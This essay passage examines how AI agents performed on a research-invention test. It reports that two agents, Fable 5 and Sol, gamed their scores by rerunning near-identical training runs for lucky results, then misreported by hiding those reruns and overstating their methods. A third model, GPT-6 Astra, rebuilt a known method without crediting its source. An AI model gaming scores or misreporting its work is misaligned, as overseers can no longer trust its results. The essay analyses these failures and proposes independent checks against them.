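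Fable 5's method brought no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training. At similar running times, the part of Sol's method that followed the rules achieved 15% of that gain, apparently because Sol copied techniques it had already learned.

Both agents reported better results than their methods justified. They repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation, even though their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate their scores. Even with a useless method, the best of ten runs that differ only by chance will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Fable 5 wrote that some of its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report did not mention its own. Both reports also described the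 agents' methods in detail without making clear that the methods were unoriginal, ineffective or both.

The task had a numerical score, so it was far easier to judge than most research, but the researchers still had to examine the agents' work closely to find out what the score meant. Rewarding the reported score would have reinforced the reruns, and rewarding an impressive report would have reinforced the exaggeration.

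Knowing the human method did not solve the problem either. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the paper in training, got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method, but did not say where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. The test covers only one invention, and its results may soon be out of date. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that such abilities were also becoming harder to measure. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most benchmarks for AI research cover narrow tasks where success is easy to verify.

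AI has advanced much further in mathematics, where it now solves problems that had been open for decades. Elasky and colleagues note that models rival the best humans where a program can check the work, but lag behind in creative writing and experimental design. A proof assistant accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how persuasive the surrounding text is, which allowed AlphaProof to learn from variants of a theorem that nobody had proved. Without a formal check, mathematics has the same problem as other fields, and Bowkis and colleagues cite cases where models wrote compelling but false proofs.

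The difference is probably due to cost as well as machine checking. An attempt at a proof requires only the computation to write it, whereas Epoch's agents spent thousands of dollars on experiments. A trainer can therefore afford far more attempts per success in mathematics.

Some AI research could become easier to check, as mathematics is. Someone other than the agent can rerun a new method with fresh random seeds, compare it with the old one at equal running time, and search earlier papers for the same idea. A reward based on those checks would be much harder to earn with a lucky run. But rerunning experiments cannot show whether a research direction is worth pursuing, or how much evidence ten related safety tests provide together.
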